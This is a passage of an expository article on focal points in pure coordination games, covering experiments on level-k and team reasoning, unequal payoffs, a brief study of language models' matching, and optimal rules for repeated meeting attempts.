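| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 37%, 40%, 22% | 34% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 18%, 8%, 74% | 58% |

Random choice would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. Most students chose the city when the two presidents were obscure, but they did no better than chance when both were famous, whichever city was in the set. Gneezy and Rottenstreich also asked other students to match a partner in identifying the item that differed from the others. In the two sets with Lincoln and Washington, 92 per cent named Shanghai and 80 per cent named Tianjin. The students trying to coordinate could have done so by choosing the item that differed.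 The presidents' fame seems to have drawn them away from it, even though fame gave them no way to choose between the two. Whether this comes from reasoning step by step about the other player or from failing to think as a team is a question for theories of focal points.

*Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017) reports on 16 games in which some subjects had to name the same thing from a category, such as car manufacturers, while others had to choose from a short list, in this case Honda, Mercedes, Ford, Ferrari and BMW. People typically coordinated better without the list, even though it gave them fewer answers to choose from. A list may leave out the answer that most people would have reached by themselves, and it draws similar attention to every name on it. For friends who have lost each other, working through a guidebook's list of sights may be worse than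 going to the first place that both would think of.

In the most recent repetition of the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, Aharon and colleagues put them to more than 20 language models, 90 times each, varying the order of the options, and compared the answers with the human data. When told simply to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people had. This gap narrowed when the instruction was to guess or to coordinate. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

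When asked only to "pick" an option, people follow their own tastes, so their answers vary. The models relied more on surface cues such as the order of the options, so their answers matched without any attempt to coordinate. Agreement alone is therefore not evidence of coordination. Making a model reason for longer did not improve matching and sometimes reduced it. After long justifications, one model often chose the first option on a shuffled list, which does not help it match a partner whose list is in a different order. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' matching to the human level or above.

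### A focal point needs a shared description

People choose a meeting place by some description of it. Anna chooses "the main entrance" or "the place where we had lunch", and she meets Ben only if he has the same description in mind and it leads him to the same spot. Schelling gives the example of people lost on a circular plain, who may naturally head for its centre. On an irregular piece of land, two mathematicians might each head for the centre of gravity, but this would fail if only one of them were a mathematician.

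The description also has to fit only one place. A couple cannot count on meeting at the lost property office if the shop has several. When Schelling gave people a map with many houses and one crossroads, they tended to choose the crossroads, and when the map had many crossroads and one house, most chose the house. On one map with a single house, eleven people chose the house and so all met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads. A house may be more eye-catching than a crossroads, but if there are three equally eye-catching houses, two people have only a one in three chance of picking the same one, and someone who notices this has a reason to look for something else.

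A railway station shows what uniqueness is worth. Anna and Ben have agreed to meet "at the entrance" and cannot phone. The station has one main entrance, facing the square, and two small side doors. Suppose that nine people in ten would go to the main entrance and the rest would divide evenly between the side doors. Then Anna and Ben meet with probability

0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815,

compared with one-third if they chose at random.

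Now give the station two equally large entrances, north and south, with one small door under a clock between them. "The main entrance" fits two places. If everyone goes to one of the large entrances, and half go to each, Anna and Ben meet half the time. The clock door is the only one of its kind, and if everyone went there, everyone would meet. But suppose that only a share q of people think of it, while the others still divide evenly between north and south. The chance of meeting becomes

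q² + (1 − q)² / 2.

| Share going to the clock door | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| one-third | 33% |
| one-half | 37.5% |
| two-thirds | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

The clock door makes a pair more likely to meet only if more than two-thirds of people choose it. Anna should go there if more than a third of people would, because it is then the single most likely place to find Ben. When between one-third and two-thirds of people choose the clock, each person is right to go there, but pairs still meet less often than if the station had no such door, because it gives them one more place to miss each other.

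The San Diego students were in much the same position. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, 22 per cent chose Tianjin, so a student who wanted to match had a better chance with either president. When the presidents were Buchanan and Pierce, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, which made it easily the best choice for each student. But the students still matched slightly less often than if they had all ignored the city and split evenly between the two presidents.

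Anna can at least foresee the problem of two equal entrances. She may be more stuck if she and Ben know different landmarks. Suppose she always cycles to the north side and has never noticed another way in, while Ben always arrives by tram on the south side. Each thinks of "the entrance" as a single place and waits there confidently, perhaps for a long time, since neither has reason to doubt it. This can happen to close friends too. They share more memories than strangers do, but there are also more places that mean something to only one of them. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, found all three effects in pure coordination problems.

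When the options look alike, people may still find a difference in how they are presented. Schelling discovered this by accident with a puzzle that gave the results of a first ballot and asked people to vote for whichever candidate would win a majority in the second. Robinson led Jones by 29 votes to 28, and 20 of 22 respondents chose Robinson. In another version, Schelling tied the two at 28 to show how hard it is to coordinate on one of two equals. But 16 of 18 chose Jones, apparently because Jones was higher on the list. Heads and tails are similar, since people customarily say "heads or tails" in that order. The two identical cafés by the park have no such order. Anna could decide that east goes before west, but she would have to believe that Ben is also thinking of compass points, and in the same order.

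On the pavement, a description helps only if it sends the two walkers to opposite sides. Isoni and colleagues built a laboratory game with this feature. Two players sat on opposite sides of an on-screen table with two discs between them, and they earned money only if they did not both claim the same disc. In some games each disc lay nearer to one player, so "take the nearer one" gave each player a different disc. In others both discs were equally far from both players, who could only choose between "the one on my left" and "the one on my right", as Anna and Ben do when they meet head-on. Neither description stands out. The experimenters expected about half the players to choose each, and used these games as the baseline in which labels help least.

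By the same logic, two pedestrians who are each slightly to their own left of centre have a cue similar to the nearer disc, and each can keep to the side they are already on. If they are walking straight at each other along the middle, their positions give them no such cue, and they have to rely on a shared habit of keeping to one side.

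## Why people choose the focal point, and when they stop

A station clock stands out, but this does not change the payoffs for meeting there. The clock's prominence gives Anna a reason to go there only if she already believes it will influence Ben, and Ben has a reason to go only if he believes the same about her. Standard game theory does not explain where such beliefs would come from.

The gap remains even when one place is better for both. Suppose that meeting at a good café is worth 10 to each friend, meeting at a plain one is worth 9, and missing each other is worth nothing. If Anna thinks that Ben will go to the good café with probability p, she can expect 10p there and 9(1 − p) at the plain one, so she should choose the good café if p is above 9/19, or about 47 per cent. But she cannot work out p from the theory. If each expects the other at the plain café, both do best by going there.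 Real players strongly favour the better option in games like this. Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal points revisited* that game theorists have had to add this as a separate principle, since their usual assumptions do not explain it.

Economists have two main explanations for why people choose the focal point. Either people assume their partner thinks less far ahead than they do and predict that partner's choice, or they ask what the pair should do.

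### Predicting a simpler partner

*Level-k theory* sorts players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player chooses without considering the partner. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy theory*, players reply to a mixture of all the levels below their own. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the evidence and finds that most people in experiments reason one to three steps ahead. There may be no real level-0 players, only level-1 players who imagine that their partners are level 0.

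In level-k models, each friend wonders what the other expects but stops after a few steps, so their choices depend on where they start. Level 0 usually stands for a random choice, but it can lean towards options with striking labels. Suppose Anna, at level 1, imagines a level-0 Ben who would go to the clock with probability 40 per cent and to each of three other spots with probability 20 per cent. Her best reply is to go to the clock with certainty. A level-2 Ben expects this and goes there too, so a weak tendency in an imagined Ben is enough to bring both friends to the clock.

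### Asking what "we" should do

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of *team reasoning*, in which Anna starts by asking what she and Ben should do, rather than by estimating where Ben is likely to go. She compares the rules that both of them could follow and does her part in the one that works best for the pair. If the station has one clock and eight platforms, "go to the clock" guarantees a meeting, while "go to a platform" succeeds one time in eight.

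Supporters of the theory expect people to reason this way only when they see themselves as a group. Bardsley and Ule suggest that a shared fate may be enough to make them see themselves this way, and players in a pure coordination game always win or lose together.

A sceptic could reply that doing your part makes sense only if your partner does theirs. Anna still needs to expect Ben to think in a certain way, though she doesn't need to expect him to choose a particular place.

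### One game, two predictions

Both theories predict that the friends will go to the clock. To see where the theories differ, suppose a town has two excellent cafés that nobody can tell apart, and one slightly worse café. Meeting at an excellent café is worth 10 to each friend, and meeting at the worse one is worth 9.

A level-1 Anna assumes Ben chooses at random. Each excellent café is then worth 10/3 to her, or about 3.3, and the plain one is worth 9/3, or 3, so she picks one of the excellent cafés. A level-2 Ben expects this and does the same, as does everyone at higher levels, so nobody above level 0 goes to the plain café. But there are two excellent cafés, so the friends meet only half the time, and their average payoff is 5.

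A team reasoner compares the rules directly. "Go to an excellent café" gives the pair an average of 5, and "go to the plain café" gives them 9. Both friends therefore go to the plain café, even though it is the worst in town, because it is the only one of its kind.

The contrast depends on how the players describe their options. Bardsley and Ule note that level-k players may also group identical options together. If Anna pictures Ben tossing a coin between "an excellent café" and "the plain café", the plain one is worth 4.5 to her and an excellent one only 2.5, so she goes to the plain café without team reasoning. Since level-k reasoning and team reasoning can both lead someone there, experimenters need evidence beyond the choice itself to tell which was used.

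### Experiments that set the theories against each other

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) asked the questions about Mannheim and Paris in *Explaining Focal Points* to try to settle why people choose focal points. They found strong support for team reasoning in Amsterdam and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in Nottingham.

The same two experiments included games much like the three cafés, for example with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) report in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* that large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, players chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that the other questions had influenced the players. The focal answers in Amsterdam were odd ones out, so players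 there may have got into the habit of looking for whatever was unique.

Crawford and colleagues object to the way these experiments measured the levels. Bardsley and colleagues treated people's free picks as level 0, and their guesses about other people's picks as level 1. But a level-1 player knows that matching a partner is a different task from picking freely, and may expect a thoughtless partner to behave differently in each. People asked to pick something may also choose what they like, whether or not it stands out. If free picks do not reveal level 0, though, researchers have to infer it from the choices they want to explain. They can guard against circular reasoning by fitting level 0 in one game and testing it in another. Crawford and Iriberri did so successfully with two games of hiding and guessing. But Faillo and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and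 Sugden, in which a level 0 that favours odd ones out, as matching games seem to require, explained choices poorly in other kinds of game.

Bardsley and Ule looked for a game in which grouping the options would not matter. Each of two players chooses a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that many units of money. If they choose different numbers, each loses the larger one. Team reasoners both choose 10, which is the best match available. Against a partner who chooses at random, however, 10 is a terrible choice. It wins 10 units one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise, an average loss of 8. In general, the average result of choosing n against a random partner is

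(n − n(n − 1) − [the sum of all whole numbers from n + 1 to 10]) / 10.

This is −5.2 for both 2 and 3, and worse for every other number. A level-1 player should therefore choose 2 or 3, and so should players at higher levels.

Forty-four people played this game in Amsterdam in 2006. They started with 30 units, worth 15 euros, from which the experimenters deducted any losses. When both players chose freely, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. The same people also played with a computer choosing at random on their partner's behalf. Only 6 of the 44 then chose 10, and 68 per cent changed their number between the two tasks, so they did not treat a human partner as a random one. They also replied poorly to the random partner, most often choosing 1, which can never win more than one unit and does slightly worse on average than 2 or 3.

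This is a serious problem for a level-k theory that starts from random choice, but less so for one in which level 0 is drawn to the largest prize, since that would also lead to 10. A second experiment, with 90 people, partly addresses that possibility. The numbers still ran from 1 to 10, but players had to do some arithmetic to find the best match, which was 7, 8 or 5 depending on the version. In the version where the answer was 8, they had to work out 8!/7!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 divided by the product of the numbers from 1 to 7. A player who didn't think was unlikely to be drawn to the answer. Even so, 46 to 50 per cent of players chose the best match in each version, and no more than 25 per cent chose a number that fitted the level-k theory based on random choice.

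The players showed some doubt about their partners. In another task, they knew that a computer would choose the best match on the partner's behalf. Thirty-five people chose a different number when a human partner was free to choose, and 26 of them chose a lower, safer one. Still, 83 per cent of those who found the right answer with the computer also chose it with the human.

### The method depends on the game

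Team reasoning sometimes failed completely when Faillo and colleagues tested it across a wider range of games, although the risky game had made it look like the usual method. In 2014, 126 students at the University of Trento each played 18 games, without learning the results until the end. In each game they saw three circles of the same colour, each showing what "you" and "the other" would get in euros if both chose it. If they chose different circles, they got nothing. Options 1 and 2 mirrored each other, and option 3 was unique. Team reasoning predicts option 3 in every game. The table gives some of the results, with one player's payoff first and the other's second.

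| Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Share choosing option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 43.7% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 5.6% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 88.9% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 11, 11 | 96.8% |

In the first six rows, level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 chooses option 3. In the last row, both theories predict that everyone chooses it. The top row is the game with the three cafés, and most students went to an "excellent café". If those students split evenly between the two excellent cafés, about 39 per cent of pairs would have met, although every pair could have met at the plain one. In the row with 11, 9 and 9, 11, about 80 per cent of pairs would have met, nearly all of them on the equal split. Level-k theory predicts this row badly, because two level-1 players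 would each choose the option that pays them 11 and would never meet.

The fourth and fifth rows differ by one euro for one player. Almost nobody chose option 3 when it paid 9 and 8, but more than two-thirds did when it paid 9 and 9, even though each of the other options paid one player more and neither player less. Across the experiment, students chose option 3 more often when it paid both players equally, and less often when both alternatives paid each player at least as much. The effect of inequality in the other two options was less clear, since it raised the share choosing option 3 in some comparisons and lowered it in others.

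Team reasoning correctly predicted whether students would choose option 3 more or less often than chance in 11 of the 18 games, and level-k theory did so in 12. In two games, both theories were wrong. Most students behaved like team reasoners in some games and like level-k reasoners in others.

It seems hard to explain all the results by modifying a single theory. Faillo and colleagues consider a version of level-k theory in which players dislike inequality. To explain the fifth row, these players would have to prefer 9 euros each to 10 for themselves and 9 for the other person, giving up a euro just to avoid being ahead. Another possibility is that some team reasoners choose a good option without noticing that there are two, and that more careful ones choose the same option because they expect this. This would fit the main patterns in Trento, but it doesn't explain why disagreement about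 the best option weakens even a label that everybody notices.

### How ten cents can spoil an obvious answer

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) studied that weakening in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. They asked students at the University of Chicago to choose between the Sears Tower, as the city's most famous skyscraper was then called, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match at either building paid both players 100 dollars, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. When a match at the Sears Tower paid 100 dollars to player 1 and 101 to player 2, with the amounts reversed for the AT&T Building, the share choosing the Sears Tower fell to 61 per cent for player 1 and 58 per cent for player 2.

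These payoffs were imaginary. The instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix* ask students to suppose that they are playing. A second game used real money. Players chose between the letters X and Y, and X was the more salient label. The chance of a match in the last column of the table is calculated from the shares in the two columns before it.

| Game | Payoffs for matching on the salient option | Payoffs for matching on the other option | Player 1 choosing the salient option | Player 2 choosing the salient option | Chance of a match |
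|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscrapers | $100, $100 | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Skyscrapers | $100, $101 | $101, $100 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Skyscrapers | $100, $110 | $110, $100 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X and Y | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X and Y | $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X and Y | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X and Y | $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

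When the players were paid real money and the payoffs were unequal, they matched less often than two people tossing coins would. The letter X stood out as much as before, but many players no longer relied on it. A team reasoner, who asks what is best for the pair, would have ignored the ten-cent difference in payoffs, because the pair loses about ten dollars if they fail to match.

The reason people missed each other also changed as the difference grew. When the difference was ten cents, 78 per cent of player 1s chose X, which was better for player 2, and 72 per cent of player 2s chose Y, which was better for player 1. Most people chose the other person's favourite, like two pedestrians who both step aside. When the difference was a dollar or more, most people chose their own favourite.

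Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain this reversal with a level-k model in which level-0 players are drawn more to high payoffs than to labels. In a simple version, suppose each level-1 player expects a partner who chooses without thinking strategically and picks the partner's own favourite 52 per cent of the time. Going to the partner's favourite is then worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60. With a difference of ten cents, insisting on your own favourite is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or $2.45, so a level-1 player gives way. With a difference of a dollar, insisting is worth 0.48 × $6, or $2.88, so the player insists. In this version, both choices come from the payoffs and a prediction about the partner, not from kindness or greed.

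The calculation explains why behaviour switches between ten cents and a dollar only if the thoughtless partner chooses their own favourite between about 50.5 and 54.5 per cent of the time. There must also be more level-1 than level-2 players, because a level-2 player expects the partner to give way over ten cents and so insists. The choices alone cannot show whether people gave way because they predicted what their partners would do or because they wanted to be generous.

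The same researchers found that some focal points survive unequal payoffs. In another paid game, players had to choose the same slice of a three-slice pie in which one slice had a different colour. In one version, this odd-coloured slice paid 5 dollars to each player, and the other two paid 6 to one player and 5 to the other. Ninety per cent chose the odd-coloured slice, and 83 per cent still did when the other slices paid 10 and 5. But when the odd-coloured slice paid 7 and 5 and the others paid 6 and 5, only 29 per cent chose it. The people in Chicago had no equal option, because each building favoured one of the players.

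### Later tests

Van Elten and Penczynski had players send suggestions to other players and studied the arguments in them. According to Isoni and colleagues, the messages contained more team reasoning when payoffs were equal and more level-k reasoning when the players disagreed about which match was best. Studying messages is more direct than inferring thoughts from choices, and the result agrees with the conclusion that Faillo and colleagues reached in Trento.

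Isoni and colleagues also consider it too extreme to say that players use labels only to break ties and ignore them whenever payoffs differ. In their earlier games with discs on a table, the rule "take the disc nearer to you" still helped players who disagreed about the discs' values, though less than it helped players who agreed. They then asked whether disagreement would do less harm if players knew less about it. In some games, each player saw only how much the discs were worth to them, so neither could tell whether their interests conflicted. The players could not ignore their own values, and they coordinated no better than pairs who could see both players' conflicting values. When neither player knew the exact values, the rule helped more, but still less than in games without conflict.

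Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger sums made people more likely to match on a salient label when both players earned the same, but made no difference when their payoffs were unequal. In *Coordination and Focality Under Gain-Loss Framing*, Poulsen and Saral (2017) found that focal points were also less effective when players had to divide losses instead of gains, and that high stakes then helped less.

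In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (2022), making the label more striking also improved coordination in games similar to the one with unequal skyscrapers, but not in every kind of game with a conflict. Bodoff (2020), in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, studied games in which one option had the salient label and another paid both players more. In the basic version, people behaved as though they expected a naive partner to choose the higher payoff.

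Even when all payoffs are equal, people do not always reason as a team. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that the San Diego students used team reasoning when the presidents were obscure, but tried to predict what stood out for others when the presidents were famous. Some of their figures fit this well. With two obscure presidents, 46 per cent of students guessed that somebody else had picked Tianjin, but 64 per cent chose it to match a partner. With Lincoln and Washington in the set, the choices were much closer to the guesses. Level-k theory does not fully explain the famous set either. Fifty-one per cent guessed that somebody else had picked Shanghai, so a student trying to match those guesses should have chosen Shanghai, but only 38 per cent did. Some students may not have followed any consistent method.

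### When one café is nearer

These results suggest how two friends could miss each other even though both know the obvious place to meet. This is an inference from laboratory games in which people played for small sums with partners they did not know, so the percentages are not predictions for friends. Suppose a town has a famous café, slightly nearer to Ben, and an ordinary one, slightly nearer to Anna. If neither had a preference, both would go to the famous one. But Ben may expect Anna to go to the café on her side of town, or he may want to save her the walk, so he goes to the ordinary one. Anna, reasoning the same way about him, goes to the famous one. If the walk is long enough to matter, each may instead stay on their own side, and they would still miss each other.

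Keeping quiet about their preferences would probably not help them, because players who knew only their own payoffs did no better. Choosing a place equally far from both of them might help, if there is only one such place. In the pie games and in Trento, most players chose the only equal option, even when it paid slightly less than the alternatives.

One side of a pavement may be drier, or closer to the door that one walker is heading for. If both walkers notice, each can either give way or try to take the better side, and they may block each other if both do the same. This problem may be weaker than in the game with X and Y, since passing resembles the game with discs, where a cue such as "the one nearer to you" still had some effect.

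## Several meeting places: using past misses to choose the next place

Even when no place stands out at the start, a miss can make one stand out. Suppose Anna and Ben can meet at the station, the fountain or the museum, and nothing about these places helps them choose. They have complete visibility, meaning that after each round both know where the other went. (Perhaps each can see the other's last position on a phone that cannot send messages.) In round 1, Anna goes to the station and Ben goes to the fountain.

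Anna can now return to the station, go to the fountain because Ben was there, or go to the museum. The friends will miss each other again if both return to their own first place or if each goes to the other's. The museum is the only place both can describe in the same way, as the place where neither has been. If both go by this description, they are certain to meet in round 2. Kuusisto and Rönnholm compare the game to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players win by showing the same hand. If one player shows rock and the other shows paper, both should show scissors next.

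One pair in three meets in round 1 and all the others meet in round 2, so the expected coordination time is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds.

With only two places, two friends need at least 2 rounds on average to meet, and success is never certain. Adding a third place makes them less likely to meet on the first attempt but makes the problem easier overall, because a miss leaves exactly one place that neither chose, which both can try next.

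### How misses create focal points

In the formal theory, a choice is a focal point if it is not structurally equivalent to any other choice, except perhaps the other player's choice of the same place. After the first miss, "Anna goes to the museum" and "Ben goes to the museum" are equivalent, but this doesn't rule out a focal point, since both choices lead to the museum. The definition is narrower than Schelling's because it depends only on the structure of the game and the record of who went where, not on fame, size or wording.

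Kuusisto and Rönnholm illustrate this with five places. Suppose the friends can choose from the three places above, a bridge and a market, and they miss each other twice.

| Place | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Anna | |
| Fountain | Ben | Anna |
| Museum | | Ben |
| Bridge | | |
| Market | | |

After round 1 there is no focal point. One friend has been to the station and the other to the fountain, so those two places mirror each other, and the three untried places look alike. After round 2, the station, the fountain and the museum each have a history that no other place shares, while the bridge and the market still look alike. The friends can therefore guarantee a meeting in round 3 by both going to the station, both to the fountain or both to the museum.

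They still have to pick the same one of these three, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm accept that this may require a convention. Anna might favour the fountain because it is the only place that both have visited. Ben might favour the museum because it is the only place that was new in the last round. Both descriptions are good, but if each friend follows their own, they will miss each other again.

The focal points appeared because, in round 2, Anna went to a place that one of the friends had already tried and Ben went to a new one. We call this a *mixed miss*. If both had gone to tried places, or both to new ones, their histories would still have mirrored each other.

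### Two rules, tried on five places

Under loop avoidance, each player rules out any choice that could, depending on what the other player does, leave the game with the same symmetries as before. The player then picks at random among the remaining choices, or among all choices if none remain.

Suppose again that Anna starts at the station and Ben at the fountain. If Anna goes to either of these places in round 2, Ben may go to the other, and they are no better off. Loop avoidance therefore rules out both places for both friends. Each instead picks the museum, the bridge or the market at random, and they meet one time in three. If they miss, one place is still untried, and both go there in round 3.

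Under wait-or-move, each player makes a random first choice. After each miss, both players choose with equal chance between their own first option and the other player's. If Anna and Ben's first choices were the station and the fountain, each tosses a coin between those two places and never tries the museum, the bridge or the market. From round 2 on, they are therefore playing the game with two places and have a one-half chance of meeting in each round.

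| | Wait-or-move | Loop avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Have met after round 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Have met after round 2 | 60% | 47% |
| Have met after round 3 | 80% | 100% |
| Have met after round 4 | 90% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.6 | 2.33 |

Loop avoidance has the lower average because it has no long runs of failure. But if the friends have time for only two rounds before the last train, wait-or-move gives them a better chance of meeting.

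### How the times grow with the number of places

Under wait-or-move with m places, one pair in m meets at once and the rest need another 2 rounds on average, for a total of 3. The expected coordination time is therefore

1/m × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3 = 3 − 2/m.

This average is always less than 3 rounds. With 100 places it is 2.98, whereas two people who forget their misses and pick at random from all the places every time need 100 rounds on average. Almost all the benefit of remembering comes from the first miss, which reduces the search to two places.

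Wait-or-move also works in two-player games where success does not mean picking the same option. After a miss, each player tosses a coin to choose between their own first option and one that would have succeeded with the other player's first option. They succeed if one stays and the other moves, so at least two of the four combinations succeed. Kuusisto and Rönnholm conclude that the average is at most 3 − 2p rounds, where p is the chance that random first choices succeed. They also prove that choice matching takes the most rounds of any such game with the same number of options, even when the players use the best rule for each game. The exception is at three options, where one game takes about 1.93 rounds with the best rule, compared with 1.67 for choice matching.

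No rule can guarantee success when m is even. When m is odd, loop avoidance leaves exactly one untried place after (m − 1)/2 misses, so success is certain by round (m + 1)/2. No structural protocol can guarantee success sooner, because the friends may make mirror-image choices every round, and each such miss uses up at most two untried places. If a rule ever has a player return to a tried place, the friends risk a miss that uses up no untried places, so only loop avoidance achieves the shortest guarantee.

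Loop avoidance takes longer as the number of places grows. With m places, the friends miss each other in the first round with probability (m − 1)/m, which leaves them with m − 2 places. Working up from one place, where they meet in the first round, gives an average of (m + 2)/3 rounds for odd m. With 99 places, they need about 34 rounds on average and are not guaranteed to meet until round 50.

Loop avoidance is faster on average when (m + 2)/3 is less than 3 − 2/m, which simplifies to

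(m − 1)(m − 6) < 0.

This holds only between 1 and 6, so for odd numbers of places, loop avoidance is faster with 3 or 5 and wait-or-move is faster with 7 or more. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove the stronger result that, except with four places, no other rule does as well as the better of these two. The table gives the shortest times any structural protocol can achieve.

| Places | Shortest average time | Rule that achieves it | Shortest guaranteed time |
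|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | wait-or-move | none |
| 3 | 1⅔ | loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | wait-or-move and infinitely many others | none |
| 5 | 2⅓ | loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | wait-or-move | none |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | wait-or-move | 4 |

(For odd numbers in general, the summary table in the paper gives a guaranteed time one round shorter than this. The theorem and the table's own entries for 3, 5 and 7 places agree with the figures here.)

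Two friends with four possible meeting places would meet sooner on average if they had a fifth. The average number of rounds they need would drop from 2½ to 2⅓, and they would be certain to meet by round 3.

### Why the best rule changes at six places

After the first miss, the friends have two tried places and n = m − 2 untried ones. Suppose each goes to a tried place with probability p, choosing evenly between the two, and to an untried place with probability 1 − p, again choosing evenly. The proof by Kuusisto and Rönnholm rests on a formula, which they call (E), for the average number of further rounds. Slightly simplified, it is

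p² × (1 + E₁/2) + 2p(1 − p) × 2 + (1 − p)² × (1 + E₂(n − 1)/n).

Each of the three terms multiplies the probability of a case by the average time that it takes.

- Both go to tried places. They use one round and meet half the time. If they miss, they need another E₁ rounds on average.
- One goes to a tried place and the other to an untried one. They are sure to miss, but the mixed miss creates a focal point, so they can meet in the next round. This takes exactly 2 rounds.
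- Both go to untried places. They use one round and meet with probability 1/n. If they miss, they need another E₂ rounds on average.

Choosing between the two tried places by coin toss gives E₁ = 2, so the first case also takes 2 rounds. Trying new places is therefore worthwhile only if the third case takes less than 2 rounds.

With three places, n is 1, so the friends are sure to meet and the third case takes 1 round. With five places, n is 3. If the friends miss each other by choosing two of the three, only one is left, so E₂ is 1 and the third case takes 1⅔ rounds. Kuusisto and Rönnholm also show that no rule can average less than 1½ rounds from a position without a focal point. Even if E₁ were 1½, the first case would take 1¾ rounds, so both friends should always try a new place, as loop avoidance prescribes.

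With six places, n is 4. If the friends try new places and miss, two untried places remain and there is still no focal point, so E₂ is at least 1½. The third case then takes at least 1 + 1½ × ¾ = 2⅛ rounds. When E₁ is 2 and E₂ is 1½, the whole formula reduces to

2 + (1 − p)²/8,

which is lowest when p is 1. Both friends should therefore stick to the two tried places, as under wait-or-move. More places only make exploring worse, since the chance of meeting at a new place falls and a single leftover place is further away.

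With four places, n is 2 and both E₁ and E₂ are 2. All three cases take 2 rounds, so every value of p gives the same average, which is why infinitely many rules are equally good.

The formula also covers missing on purpose. With six or more places, the friends gain nothing by aiming for a mixed miss. A mixed miss guarantees that they meet in the next round, but they cannot meet in the current one, so the plan takes two rounds. Tossing coins also takes two rounds on average.

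### Crawford and Haller's precedents

This approach comes from Crawford and Haller, who assume that the players have *no common language* for describing the game. Anna may call a place "the first" and Ben may call it "the third", so they can't use labels to coordinate. They can recognise places only by what has happened there. A past event that guides later choices is a *precedent*, and Crawford and Haller treat precedents as focal points.

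The assumption limits the players to *attainable* pairs of strategies. As Goyal and Janssen define them, these pairs obey much the same restriction as structural protocols. Crawford and Haller's working hypothesis is that the players use the best attainable pair. With three options, the players therefore choose at random first and, after a miss, rule out both of their first choices, as in loop avoidance. According to Kuusisto and Rönnholm, Crawford and Haller also observed that a rule equivalent to wait-or-move is best for six options, but did not prove it.

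In some of Crawford and Haller's examples, players sometimes choose early on a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some other strategy whatever the partner does. They do this hoping to create a useful precedent.

A simple calculation shows how this can pay. Suppose there are six meeting places, and each friend may also stay at home, where no meeting is possible. Staying at home can't succeed in that round. But if Ben stays at home and Anna goes to the station, the station becomes the only place that anyone has visited, and both can go there next. Suppose each friend goes out with probability 0.7, choosing a place at random, until at least one of them has gone out. If both go out and miss, they use wait-or-move. The average time T then satisfies

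T = 0.42 × 2 + 0.49 × 2⅔ + 0.09 × (1 + T),

where the three terms cover one friend going out, both going out and neither going out. T comes to about 2.46 rounds, compared with 2.67 if both always go out. Staying at home works because it lets the other person choose.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm exclude options that can never succeed because they say rational players would not choose them. The calculation suggests that rational players sometimes would choose them, at least when each can see what the other did. The optimal times in the table therefore apply only to friends who have to go somewhere in every round.

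### When several rules are equally good

Goyal and Janssen see a difficulty in Crawford and Haller's version of the game, where the players have to stay coordinated after their first success. Suppose there are two cafés, and Anna and Ben have just met at the east one. They can keep meeting every round by always returning there or by alternating between the two cafés. Either plan works if both friends follow it, but if Anna returns and Ben alternates, they miss each other in the next round.

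This problem doesn't arise with three cafés. If the friends meet at one of them in the first round, the other two still look alike, so "the other café" no longer identifies a single place. If they first miss each other and then meet at the third café, neither of the two cafés where they missed stands out to both of them. In both cases, returning to the café where they met is the only plan that is sure to work. Goyal and Janssen therefore accept that Crawford and Haller's theory succeeds for three options, and sometimes for five, depending on how much the players discount later rounds. They argue that for two, four, and six or more options, several plans are equally good.

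The theory, like team reasoning about where to meet, succeeds only if there is one best plan. Saying that the players choose a best pair of strategies assumes they can decide together, which they have no means of doing. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some convention must exist before rational players can build another on it.

They add that even "do the same again" depends on a shared description. Their example uses two invented languages whose words change meaning at a certain date, but the same problem can arise with an ice-cream van. Suppose Anna and Ben met on Monday beside a van parked at the fountain, and on Tuesday the van is at the bridge. If Anna thinks of the meeting place as the van and Ben thinks of it as the fountain, each returns to "the same place" and they miss each other.

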